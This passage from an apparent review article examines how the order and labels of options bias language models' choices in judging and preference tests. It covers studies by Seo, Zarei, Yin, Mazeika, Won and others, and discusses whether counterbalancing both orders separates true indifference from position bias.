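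As with JEV, a model's own confidence is a fair guide to which choices are close. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, the same kind of model as JEV. Across most of their tests, which included misleading cues as well as swaps, these models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those they had given a probability above 0.9.

Treating the push as fixed is still a simplification, because it evidently depends on the options too. Buchanan and Foster estimated the push for Qwen 3 8B at 0.30 logits towards the first slot on one selection of portfolio pairs and 0.97 logits towards the second slot on another.

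An outsider also can't always tell which pairs are close for a given model. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, pick the best of three or four images for each of 300 written requests, such as one for a Chilean family lunch. People had already rated the images. When Seo rotated the order of the images, the model changed its choice on 62.8% of the requests where the ratings were closest together and 53.6% of those where they were furthest apart. A weak judge may see little difference between images that people rate very differently, so nearly every choice may be close for it.

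### A prior for certain labels

The best-known explanation for these leanings is that a model might give the token "A" more probability than "B" before the content of the options has any influence. Researchers call this a prior for the label. Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in multiple-choice exams and then removed them. They concluded in 2023 that this prior was the main cause of inconsistent answers and that the option's position was secondary. They corrected for the prior by estimating it and removing it from the model's probabilities.

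Labruna and colleagues argued against this conclusion because they found large order effects when answers were doubtful. But their reading-test prompts always labelled the first answer A and the second B, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of position. The portfolio experiment has the same limitation, so Buchanan and Foster call the effect a "first-position/A-label bias".

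Seo separated the effects of position and label for the image judge. In the main experiment, with the images labelled A to D, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 48.8% of 900 calls. An unbiased judge would have chosen it in 27.8%, since a third of the requests had three images and the rest had four. When Seo replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order, the model chose the first image in 51.8% of calls. It also changed its choice on 62.7% of requests when Seo rotated the order of the images.

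This judge still favored the first image without the letter A, so the letter did not cause the leaning. Two further checks ruled out other features of the set-up. The original prompt asked the model to rank all the images, which might have led it to start with the first, but it still chose the first image in 44.8% of calls when it only had to name one. Three rotations don't put each of four images in every slot, so Seo added a fourth. The first slot then won 52.5% of the time, and the remaining slots won 20.4%, 14.4% and 12.8%.

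This result is compatible with the one from 2023, because Zheng and colleagues studied written exam questions, and a text model may well have a strong prior for a letter even if an image judge has none. Both causes can also operate in the same model. To find out which causes are present, an experimenter has to repeat the test with arbitrary labels on the model and task being studied, as Seo did.

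### A pull towards a slot

If the label isn't responsible, the position in the list must be. But saying that the model tends to choose the first option describes the behaviour without explaining it. Two experiments narrow down why position affects the choice.

In the first, Seo ran the next larger model of the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the same 300 requests. It chose the first image in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the share expected without any leaning. The larger model ran at reduced numerical precision, but the smaller one kept its leaning at that precision too. The 8B model still changed its choice on 43% of requests when the images rotated, so its choices depended on order in some way that did not favour the first slot overall.

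Model size doesn't reliably predict position bias. Norman and colleagues found the most bias among small and cheap judges. But on portfolios of equal value, Llama 3.1 chose by position in 37.8% of pairs with 8 billion parameters and in 58.9% with 70 billion.

In the second experiment, the position bias shifted when the researchers rearranged the rest of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles. They equalised the length of the summaries, since judges tend to favour the longer one, and showed each pair in both orders. The article came before the two summaries in one layout and after them in the other.

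When the article came last, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a leaning towards the second summary. Among the pairs that order decided, the second slot won 3.6 times as often as the first. With the article at the top, the first slot won 52 times as often as the second. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the favoured summary was the one next to the article. (Order decided between 24% and 53% of the pairs, depending on the model and layout.)

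The summaries carried the labels A and B in both layouts, so a fixed prior for either letter can't explain why the favourite changed. A fixed preference for the first or last place can't explain it either. These judges seem to respond to where an option stands relative to other text that matters for the task, which may be one reason the same model can lean towards the first slot in one study and the second in another. Preference tests usually have no article, but they have instructions before the options and often a reminder about the answer format after them. Moving these might shift the bias in the same way.

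### Attention and position encoding

The order of options can affect a language model's choice because of how the model is built. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from other tokens through attention. In most chat models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the second option's tokens can use information from the other option. Attention also uses a position encoding, a signal that marks where each token is in the text. Swapping two options therefore changes how the model processes each one.

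Zarei and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that this one-way attention is biased towards earlier positions, and Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a long text. Neither result predicts that a judge will favour whichever summary is next to the article. Claude Haiku 4.5 leans in opposite directions on names and summaries, so its architecture alone can't determine which way it leans.

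Other researchers have looked for traces of position bias inside the model. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple formula that makes a prediction from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The probe used activations from only one order of a pair to predict whether the judge would choose differently if the order were swapped. It worked on new pairs for all four judges tested, and did better than predictions that didn't use activations.

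This is useful for spotting fragile choices without running both orders, but it doesn't identify a cause. The portfolio results suggest that a choice is fragile when the content doesn't strongly favour either option. A probe could do well just by detecting these near-ties, without detecting what makes the model favour one position. To show that attention or position encoding is responsible, researchers would have to change that part of the computation while keeping the text the same, and check whether the position bias disappears.

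### Habits learned in training

Models could also have learned to favor a position from their training text. Labruna and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results on an online debating forum. The models had to pick the more persuasive of two replies, one of which had changed the original poster's mind. All five models did far better when that reply came second. Gemma 3 12B was right 82% of the time in that order and 30% in the other. On general questions with longer answers, four of the five had instead favored the first answer. In written debates a later argument often answers an earlier one, so the models may have learned to expect the stronger argument at the end. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A test would require training otherwise identical models on texts with and without the pattern.

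Training can remove a position bias. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to choose portfolios with a set tolerance for risk. Their first version, trained to be nearly indifferent to risk, chose the first option 57.3% of the time. They then added two penalties to the training objective. One applied when the model gave the two letters different logits even though both stood for the same portfolio, and the other when the difference between the logits failed to reverse after the portfolios were swapped. The new version chose the first option 49.9% of the time. However, they had also raised the scale of the logits, because at the old scale the content had too little effect to outweigh position, so we can't attribute the improvement to the penalties alone. The result also doesn't show whether ordinary training causes the bias.

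Tests of the typed decision models hint that later training, or the way a model has to answer, can bring position bias back. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had the bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. Swapping the order changed up to 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. One of the eight, Clef, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that Cloudflare adapted to return probabilities. Swapping changed more than 8 in 100 of Clef's verdicts, but no more than 6 in 100 of the original Qwen model's. Unlike Clef, the original model wrote an explanation before its verdict, and the two received the question in different formats. It isn't yet clear whether the extra training, the format or the missing explanation caused the difference.

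### Alphabetical order and the wording of the question

Blumer and colleagues measured two more influences that are easily mistaken for position bias or can accidentally strengthen it. They tested numbers and the names of imaginary cities as well as baby names, and recorded how often the winning option had some irrelevant property, such as coming first in the alphabet.

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the alphabetically earlier baby name 59% of the time and the first name in the prompt 52% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the alphabetically earlier name 50% of the time and the first name in the prompt 82% of the time. Because every pair appeared in both orders, the two effects can be separated. If the experimenters had listed each pair alphabetically, as many programs do by default, both models would have seemed to favour the first position. Swapping the options would reveal Haiku's position bias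 but not Gemini's alphabetical leaning, because a name keeps its place in the alphabet wherever it appears in the prompt. That leaning is a content effect by the definition used here, although parents are unlikely to want it to affect the choice.

Blumer and colleagues write that all five models leaned towards the first baby name, but for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini the lean was one percentage point and not statistically significant. With imaginary cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first option only 39% of the time, so even changing the kind of name can produce a bias where there was no significant one.

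The wording of the question changed the strength of these leanings. All 50 versions asked for a preference between two items, such as "Which of these two names would you champion?" Commands tended to push Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the first option, and wordings with an inserted phrase, such as "in your opinion", pushed it somewhat towards the second. Leanings were stronger with verbs of deciding and judging than with verbs of feeling. Another language model sorted the wordings into these groups, and the differences between the groups are only rough, so they are a reason to be careful with wording but not a basis for rules about writing prompts. But the effect of a given wording was not due to chance, since a version that favoured the first option for names tended to do the same for cities.

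When asked which of two names it "would put first", the model nearly always chose the one that comes first in the alphabet, apparently because it took the question as a request to sort. With numbers, only 0.2% of its answers to this question contradicted the best-fitting ranking, compared with a third when it was asked which number it would "personally fancy". By the usual tests of consistency, the most coherent preferences in the experiment therefore came from the "put first" question, which the model seems not to have treated as being about preferences.

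## Does choosing by position mean that the model is indifferent?

A model that chooses by position may have no preference between the options, or it may have a preference too weak to overcome its position bias. At temperature 0 the two cases look the same, because the model picks the same slot in both orders. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answer. Either option would do if the model is indifferent, but if it has a weak preference, then in one of the two orders it picks the option it would otherwise have rejected.

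### Picking A to call a tie

Mazeika and colleagues defend the first reading in an appendix to *Utility Engineering*. They used forced choices between two states of the world, labelled A and B, and in most of the experiments ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the options and pooled the answers from both orders. Then they fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry that describes the value of each option $x$ by a bell curve with a mean $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$:

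$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Larger variances pull the odds towards even.

The larger models mostly chose the same option in both orders, but even the strongest sometimes chose the same letter both times. In a random sample of five low-confidence pairs per model, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model with no preference still has to answer, so it uses a fixed letter as a placeholder. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into an even split between the options, which correctly records a tie.

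The researchers' most intuitive evidence for indifference comes from a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. So the model responded to the amount of money, and chose by letter only at an amount in between, where the car and the money might well be worth about the same to it. The researchers also found that averaging over both orders made scores markedly better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

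The identical portfolios that Buchanan and Foster used offer further support, because we know the right answer is a tie. A model could express this by splitting its answers evenly. GPT-4o instead gave one letter more than 99% of its probability on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave one letter practically all of it. These models settle on a letter when the options are identical, but this doesn't show that a model is indifferent whenever it settles on a letter.

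### When order overrides a preference

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, argue that order can also reverse a real preference. They had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, choose between job applicants' résumés and between wall colours for a child's room. The colour prompt listed two colours without letter labels and asked for the name of the better one, so a leaning towards one position couldn't be label bias.

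They show each pair equally often in both orders, at temperatures 0 and 1, and sort it into one of three classes:

| Class | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile preference | The same slot wins in both orders | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifference | The same slot wins in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

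Here is a made-up example of the middle class. Suppose option a is worth 5 to a model, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. If a comes first, it wins by 5.2 to 5.1, and if b comes first, it wins by 5.3 to 5. The order decides which option the model chooses, even though b is worth more to it.

We can now add random noise to the first option's total, drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4. When a is first, it wins if the noise is above −0.1, which has probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. When b is first, it wins if the noise is above −0.3, which has probability 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, so the noise reveals a preference for b that the fixed bonus had hidden.

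The colour experiment tested three models at four levels of quality, with one pair of colours for each of the twelve conditions. At temperature 0, the same position won at least 98% of the time in all twelve. We can't infer from this how common it is for order to decide a pair, because Yin and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which neither colour consistently won. At temperature 1, they ran 600 comparisons per pair, and the model significantly favoured one colour in eight of the twelve conditions.

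Most of these leanings were slight. In five of the eight, the favoured colour won 56% of the time or less. The p-values match a one-sided test, which assumes that someone had predicted the winning colour. A two-sided test leaves seven significant results, and a strict correction for testing twelve pairs leaves three. The three that look solid are Llama 3 8B's preference for hot pink over burgundy (65% of the time) and Claude 3 Haiku's preferences for pale linen over oyster (64%) and black over hot pink (61%). With résumés, five of twelve conditions showed a significant preference, and the largest was a 66% to 34% split.

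A comparison of male and female applicants in the same study gives a clearer case of order overriding a preference. GPT-4o-mini chose between two good résumés, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and the names also traded résumés so that neither sex had the better one. At temperature 1, the model chose the woman 40.6% of the time when she came first, and the man only 6.2% of the time when he came first. The second applicant therefore usually won in both orders, and anyone who recorded only the most common answer would have called the choice order-decided. Yet over both orders the woman won 67% of the time. The model was not indifferent between the names, but its leaning was too weak to beat the pull of the second slot. (Few employers would want this preference, but it does depend on the content of the options.)

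### A better fit doesn't single out indifference

The improvement in fit is a good reason to pool both orders. It's much weaker evidence that the models were indifferent, because pooling should also improve the fit if a slot adds a constant bonus to whichever option is in it.

In the earlier case, the first slot adds 1 logit and the poem has a content lead of 0.5, so at temperature 1 the poem wins 82% of the time in first place and 38% in second. Either figure alone is misleading, and the second wrongly suggests that the model prefers the other option. The average is 60%, which correctly puts the poem ahead. When the position bonus is constant, an option's pooled share is above one half exactly when its content lead is positive, so pooling recovers the order of the options. Scores fitted to pooled answers will then predict better, even if the model isn't indifferent about any pair.

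The car results fit a constant bonus just as well. The difference in value between the money and the car would be smaller than the bonus at $3,000 and larger at $1,000 and $10,000. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" both times.

A high overall fit doesn't help decide between the two readings either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted scores predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. This is good evidence that most of their choices follow a ranking. But the two readings differ only on the close pairs, and most of the pairs included in such a figure may not be close.

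A public argument led to the appendix. After critics posted examples of strong order effects, one participant in an online forum accepted that pooling controls for order, but argued that the preferences must be weak at best if order often outweighs them. Another replied that order is just one of many sources of variance in the Thurstonian model, and that this variance shrinks as models grow. The paper's first author pointed to the new appendix, which explains the order effects in terms of indifference.

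A slot has a systematic effect on choices, which the reply about variance overlooks. The Thurstonian model treats the scatter in one option's value as random and independent of the scatter in the other's. But a slot bonus always favors the same slot, and the experimenter knows which option was there. If the experimenter fits the bonus as noise, a language model with a firm habit and a small but steady preference will look undecided. The critic's inference goes too far in the other direction, since order can decide every close pair while the model has strong preferences in the other pairs.

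Another critic reported a more extreme case, in which GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving a life in one order and almost certainly chose the life when the options were swapped. The first author got different results and asked whether the critic was sure. If the report is right, it casts some doubt on the indifference reading, which would imply that the model is indifferent between a life and $30. The critic also proposed scoring "this outcome as option A" and "this outcome as option B" as two separate outcomes. The difference between their scores would measure the effect of position in dollars or lives.

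### Temperature as a probe

Yin and colleagues recommend asking each question repeatedly at a higher temperature to recover weak preferences. At temperature 0, the answers show only which option is more likely in each order, but at higher temperatures their frequencies also show how much more likely it is.

The method works best at intermediate temperatures. With the same content lead of 0.5 and slot bonus of 1, the poem's pooled share is:

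| Temperature | Poem first | Poem second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 44% | 56% |

At very low temperatures order decides nearly every answer, and at very high ones every answer approaches a coin toss.

A strong enough position bonus hides a preference even at temperature 1. A model that favors one option's content by 1 logit would choose that option 73% of the time if position had no effect. If the first slot adds a bonus of 6 logits, the model chooses the preferred option 99.9% of the time when it comes first and 0.7% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 50.3%. No realistic number of trials would distinguish 50.3% from an even split.

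Something like this may have happened with the résumés. In the main experiment at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first of the two strongest résumés in all 192 comparisons. In the 600-trial follow-up, the strongest résumés split 50% to 50%. That would count as indifference in the table of classes, but a model that always picks the first option produces an even split whatever it prefers. Yin and colleagues accept that when the split is even, they can't determine with their method why order decides the choice. A Claude Opus model's answers to eight questions of taste, such as which café name is better, also split almost evenly. Won and colleagues note that the model might have been indifferent or might have been choosing by position.

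A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove indifference. With 600 independent answers, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Llama 3 8B chose beige over off-white 52% of the time, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 48% to 56%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 9,600 answers.

More data creates the opposite problem. Two different options will hardly ever have exactly equal logits, so with enough trials almost every pair would count as a fragile preference. A better test would set a margin in advance, say within 2 percentage points of 50%, and call a model indifferent only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. Researchers would still have to use their own judgment, not the data, to decide how small a leaning is too small to matter.

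Some leanings at temperature 1 may also have little to do with taste in the ordinary sense. The models answered with the name of a colour, and one name may just be a more probable phrase after a question about children's rooms. This would still be a content effect as defined here, because it stays with the option when the option changes position, but it would be a preference only in a weak sense.

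Yin and colleagues mainly tested three models, which were small at the time and are now old. They also checked the larger Claude Sonnet 4 for position bias in colours, but they tested only the three small models for hidden preferences. Repeating that test on current models can be difficult because some, especially reasoning models, don't let users set the temperature. If a reasoning model does allow it, a higher temperature also randomises the reasoning, so the result no longer isolates the final choice. Buchanan and Foster avoided both problems by testing only models that answer without reasoning and have adjustable settings. For models with downloadable weights, researchers can read the logits instead of sampling.

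### The favoured slot changes with quality

If a fixed letter or slot were simply a model's way of calling a tie, we might expect it to use the same one throughout. The appendix to *Utility Engineering* says that models do tend to lean the same way on all their low-confidence pairs. In the experiments with colours and résumés, though, the favoured slot changed with the quality of the options. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the first option at temperature 1:

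| Model and task | Best options | Second level | Third level | Worst options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

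Every row starts above 50 and ends far below it. Each colour figure comes from a single pair, so something unusual about that pair could explain it, but the résumé figures combine four professions and show the same pattern.

Neither a constant bonus for the first slot nor a fixed signal for ties can explain this. The models must take some account of how good the options are, since the direction of the order effect depends on it. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a standard learned in training, then overrates good options and underrates bad ones, so that coming first helps a good option and hurts a bad one. They offer this only as a possibility, and they don't see how it would extend to three options, where GPT-4o-mini sometimes favoured the middle one. At temperature 0, for example, it always chose whichever of eggshell white, antique white and ivory was in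 the middle.

Buchanan and Foster's data allow a more direct test. If choosing by position is a way to signal a tie, the slot bonus should be large on close pairs and shrink as the choice gets easier. They measured the bonus on each pair of portfolios and sorted the pairs into thirds by predicted difficulty. For Llama 3.1 70B, the bonus averaged 0.56 logits and differed by only 0.07 between thirds. This looks like a constant bonus that is large enough to decide the close pairs. Llama 3.1 70B was also the model that chose by position most often on portfolios of equal value. For Gemma 2 9B, the bonus averaged 0.79 and differed by 0.90 between thirds, so it depended heavily on the pair. The summary figures don't show whether the bonus was largest on close pairs, as it would be if it signaled ties. Different models may well choose by position for different reasons.

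### Ties and failures to compare

An agent may also lack a preference because it hasn't ranked the two options at all, which is different from ranking them equally. Mazeika and colleagues mention such unranked pairs, called preferential gaps. The standard way to tell a gap from a tie is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take $3,001 over the car, but someone who can't compare cars with money will probably still be undecided. A model that always answers "A" could be in either state, and pooling records both as an even split.

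Some models seem to make this distinction when the answer format lets them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" alongside the two options. When asked what they preferred in general, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, whereas Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", which suggests that the question left out a relevant detail more than that the model preferred both options equally.

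A model that gives neutral answers can still favor some options when it has to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisits the result from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o picked that answer for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, some countries came out ahead of others, even though the experimenters compared each pair in both orders and combined the results.

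If GPT-4o had been indifferent and had stuck to one side for that reason, the combined scores would all have been equal. Either it had weak preferences that it didn't report, or the four-point scale created preferences that it didn't otherwise have. Developers also train models to say that all lives are equal, so "No preference" may be a learned reply to a sensitive question rather than a report of indifference.

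In the most extreme cases, models choose by position regardless of the options. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates how much models would pay for particular features, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no order bias. Llama's choices would look the same if it were indifferent to every price and feature, if it had preferences but a much stronger bias toward the first option hid them, or if it were not comparing the options at all.

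### Where the readings make different predictions

A price list offers a way to test the two readings against each other. Economists often use one to find out what something is worth to a person. One option stays the same while the other improves from row to row, and the person marks where they would switch. *I Choose For You* (2026), an experiment with human subjects, allows only one switch per list, on the assumption that each person has a single point of indifference. For a model with a position bias, that point can widen into a range of prices where the order of the options decides the answer.

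Suppose $3,000 is worth exactly as much to the model as the car, every doubling of the money adds 1 logit to its value, and the first slot adds 1 logit to whichever option is in it. At temperature 0, order then decides the choice at every price between $1,500 and $6,000. If the first slot adds only 0.1 logits, the range shrinks to between about $2,800 and $3,200. GPT-4o's answers at three prices fit either range, and anything in between, because they show only that the range includes $3,000 and lies between $1,000 and $10,000.

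If the model were strictly indifferent, order would decide its choice only within a very narrow range of amounts, because a few dollars more or less should break the tie. Strict indifference could not explain order deciding the choice at both $2,000 and $5,000, but a looser kind could, in which the model treats two options as tied whenever they are close enough. To distinguish this looser indifference from a slot bonus, we have to look at the probabilities inside the range.

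With the larger bonus and a temperature of 1, a model that lists the money first should choose it 50% of the time at $1,500, 73% at $3,000 and 88% at $6,000. The price affects how often the model gives its usual answer, even where that answer stays the same. A model that answered "A" to signal a tie should do so about equally often throughout the range, with a sharp change at each end.

Another test is to change the prompt layout so that the position bias is weaker. If the bias was overriding weak preferences, the model should now choose by position over a narrower range of prices, with preferences reappearing near the edges of the old range. If the model was choosing by position because the options were tied, the new layout might switch its choice from "A" to "B", but it should still choose by position at the same prices. Letting the model reason first is less useful here, because some models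 then stop choosing by position, and the reasoning may have created a preference that wasn't there before.

The experimenter could also add a "no preference" answer and run the price list again. If the model was indifferent at the prices where it chose by position, it should now give that answer there and hardly anywhere else. If it instead chooses the car at $2,000 and the money at $5,000, then it had preferences at those prices, and the order of the options was hiding them.

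## What does showing both orders remove, and what does it hide?

The standard remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, in which the experimenter shows every pair equally often in each order and averages the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls reordering the options the only workable remedy for models that run on a company's servers and return only text. Counterbalancing stops a constant position bias from favouring either option, but the average can then be the same for a model with no preference and a model that ignored the options.

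### What cancels in the average

If the poem has a content lead of $d$ logits and the first slot adds a constant $b$, the poem leads by $d + b$ when shown first and $d - b$ when shown second, which average to $d$. Researchers who study human perception rely on the same symmetry. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, people compare two stimuli shown one after the other, and a bias in how they decide shifts the results for the two orders in opposite directions.

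Averaging the two orders cancels the slot effect completely only if coming first helps both options equally. Let $d$ be the poem's lead without any slot effect. If coming first adds 1 logit to the poem but 0.4 to the surnames, the lead is $d + 1$ when the poem comes first and $d - 0.4$ when the surnames do. The mean is $d + 0.3$, so the average still overstates the poem's lead by 0.3 logits. Yin and colleagues' results with colours and résumés suggest that the slot effect can differ between options, since the favoured slot changed with their quality.

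Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested how well averaging works in practice. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. They had drawn the sets at random, so neither answer should have been chosen more often overall. They made 32 versions of each question by independently varying the order of the sets, the order of the labels, the type of label, the wording and whether the model had to justify its answer.

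GPT-4 chose the option listed first 63% of the time, and when the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74% of the time. In the worst version, where B also came first, it chose B 92% of the time. Telling the model that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. But when Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 versions, one arbitrarily chosen set won 50.01% of the time, very close to the 50% expected if order and labels had no effect.

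They also point out that a coin flip would be just as unbiased. To check that averaging had not just produced coin flips, they compared GPT-4's answers on single words with a rough outside measure of word similarity, and found that averaging improved accuracy. Researchers can't run this check on a preference test because it has no outside measure of the right answer.

### Two behaviours with the same score

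A model that always picks the first slot gets a pooled share of 0.5 on every pair. A model that chooses each option about half the time within each order gets the same share, so averaging across the orders hides the difference between the two models.

Won and colleagues showed in July 2026 how this can mislead a study of values. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which no rule forces either choice. Eight are workplace trade-offs, and the other ten set values such as tradition and innovation against each other. The researchers asked in Korean for a single letter, and swapped the letters for half of the 40 draws per dilemma.

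To summarise how firmly a model chooses, they used a concentration index, which they call extremity. If $P_i$ is the pooled share of one of the two options in dilemma $i$, the index is

$$\text{extremity} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,|P_i - 0.5|$$

The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same option within each dilemma, and 0 if its choices split evenly in every dilemma. A high value doesn't necessarily indicate firm commitment, nor a low value neutrality.

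On a dilemma about fairness and the aggregate good, Claude Fable 5 chose the same side 93% of the time, changing its letter when the options swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws under both arrangements, so its pooled share for each side was exactly 0.5. Pooling the two orders made this position bias look like perfect balance.

The table gives the index for all nine models, with the number of order-decided dilemmas, meaning those with the same most frequent letter under both arrangements. The last column is the share of dilemmas that were not order-decided:

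| Model | Index | Order-decided, of 18 | Share not order-decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

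The three models with the lowest index also have the most dilemmas decided by the order of the options. DeepSeek answered "B" 95% of the time, so the test provides very little evidence about its values, even though the index alone would suggest it has hardly any leanings.

### A correlation built into the measures

Across the nine models, the index and the share of order-decided dilemmas have a correlation of −0.986. This is unsurprising, because both measures are calculated from the same answers and each order-decided dilemma lowers the highest index a model can reach. A dilemma on which the model always gives the same letter has a pooled share of 0.5 and adds nothing to the index. If half of a model's dilemmas are like this, its index can't be above 0.5, however firmly it chooses on the rest.

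The last column of the table is therefore an approximate ceiling for the index. Every model except DeepSeek reaches 82% to 100% of its ceiling. DeepSeek slightly exceeds its ceiling of zero because a dilemma counts as order-decided even if the model sometimes gives the other letter. If a model answers "B" 20 times out of 20 in one arrangement and 17 out of 20 in the other, the pooled share is 0.425 and the dilemma contributes 0.15 before averaging.

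The correlation barely changes when Won and colleagues leave out DeepSeek (−0.966) or all four Anthropic models (−0.991). They read this stability as a property of the index rather than as evidence about the models, and put more weight on the results from dilemmas that order didn't decide. Opus had an index of 0.62 on its seven such dilemmas, and Sonnet had 0.87 on its nine, not far below GPT-5.5. Sonnet's overall index of 0.48 therefore combines dilemmas where it split nearly evenly with dilemmas where it chose firmly.

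A very low index is suspicious in itself. A fair coin tossed 40 times rarely gives exactly 20 heads, so a model that was truly balanced on all 18 dilemmas would have an average index of about 0.125. DeepSeek's 0.06 is lower than chance would produce, because the model consistently favored one letter and swapping the letters divided its choices almost evenly between the two options.

### How many would look order-decided by chance?

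A balanced model will sometimes favour the same letter in both arrangements by luck. With 20 draws per arrangement, a fair coin gives a 10–10 tie 17.6% of the time, so each letter has the majority 41.2% of the time. The probability that the same letter has it in both arrangements is

$$2 \times 0.412^2 \approx 0.339$$

For 18 dilemmas, this gives the chance floor of about six. DeepSeek's 18 is far above it, and Opus's 11 would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.017. Sonnet's nine is not clearly above the floor (probability about 0.12), and Won and colleagues treat Sonnet's position bias as undetermined.

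The count alone is weak evidence for the Opus result. If all nine models were tossing coins, at least one would produce a result that unlikely about 14% of the time. But the count ignores the size of each majority, treating 11 to 9 the same as 20 to 0. In the fairness dilemma, Opus gave the same letter 40 times in a row, which a fair coin would do about once in 550 billion sets of 40 tosses.

The floor also assumes that the model is balanced on every dilemma, and Sonnet clearly isn't. If a model decides dilemmas by coin toss, about one in three should look order-decided by luck, and the rest should have an average index of about 0.16. Sonnet's nine remaining dilemmas average 0.87, so at most one of them could be a coin toss. Sonnet therefore probably did choose by position on some dilemmas, although its count of nine order-decided dilemmas doesn't establish this.

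Won and colleagues suggest sharpening the measure with more draws or with an exact test of the letter counts for each dilemma. The exact test would be more useful because it accounts for how lopsided each set of answers is. More draws alone would raise the chance floor, because ties would become rarer. The floor would be about 42% with 100 draws per arrangement and would approach 50% as the number grew.

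### The same models through other access routes

The researchers had reached the models through different programs. They used Anthropic's command-line client for the Claude models, for example, and a general program for running AI agents for DeepSeek. Such a program can add its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. They then repeated the test on the three models with the lowest index, using the providers' programming interfaces directly, both without reasoning and with reasoning allowed:

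| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct, no reasoning | Direct, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Order-decided, of 18 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| | Index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Order-decided, of 18 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| | Index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Order-decided, of 18 | 18 | No usable answers | 4 |
| | Index | 0.06 | No usable answers | 0.63 |

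The original low readings evidently weren't fixed traits of the models. DeepSeek's index rose tenfold, and the model now chose based on content in most dilemmas. Someone using only the original client could have called DeepSeek neutral on values.

The cause of the change is less clear. For the two Claude models, nearly all of the rise in the index came from switching to direct access, and reasoning was off both before and after the switch. Won and colleagues acknowledge this, although elsewhere they blame the client for suppressing Opus's reasoning. For DeepSeek, the client and the reasoning setting changed together, because the model returns empty answers through direct access if it has no room to reason. Its jump from 0.06 to 0.63 therefore can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

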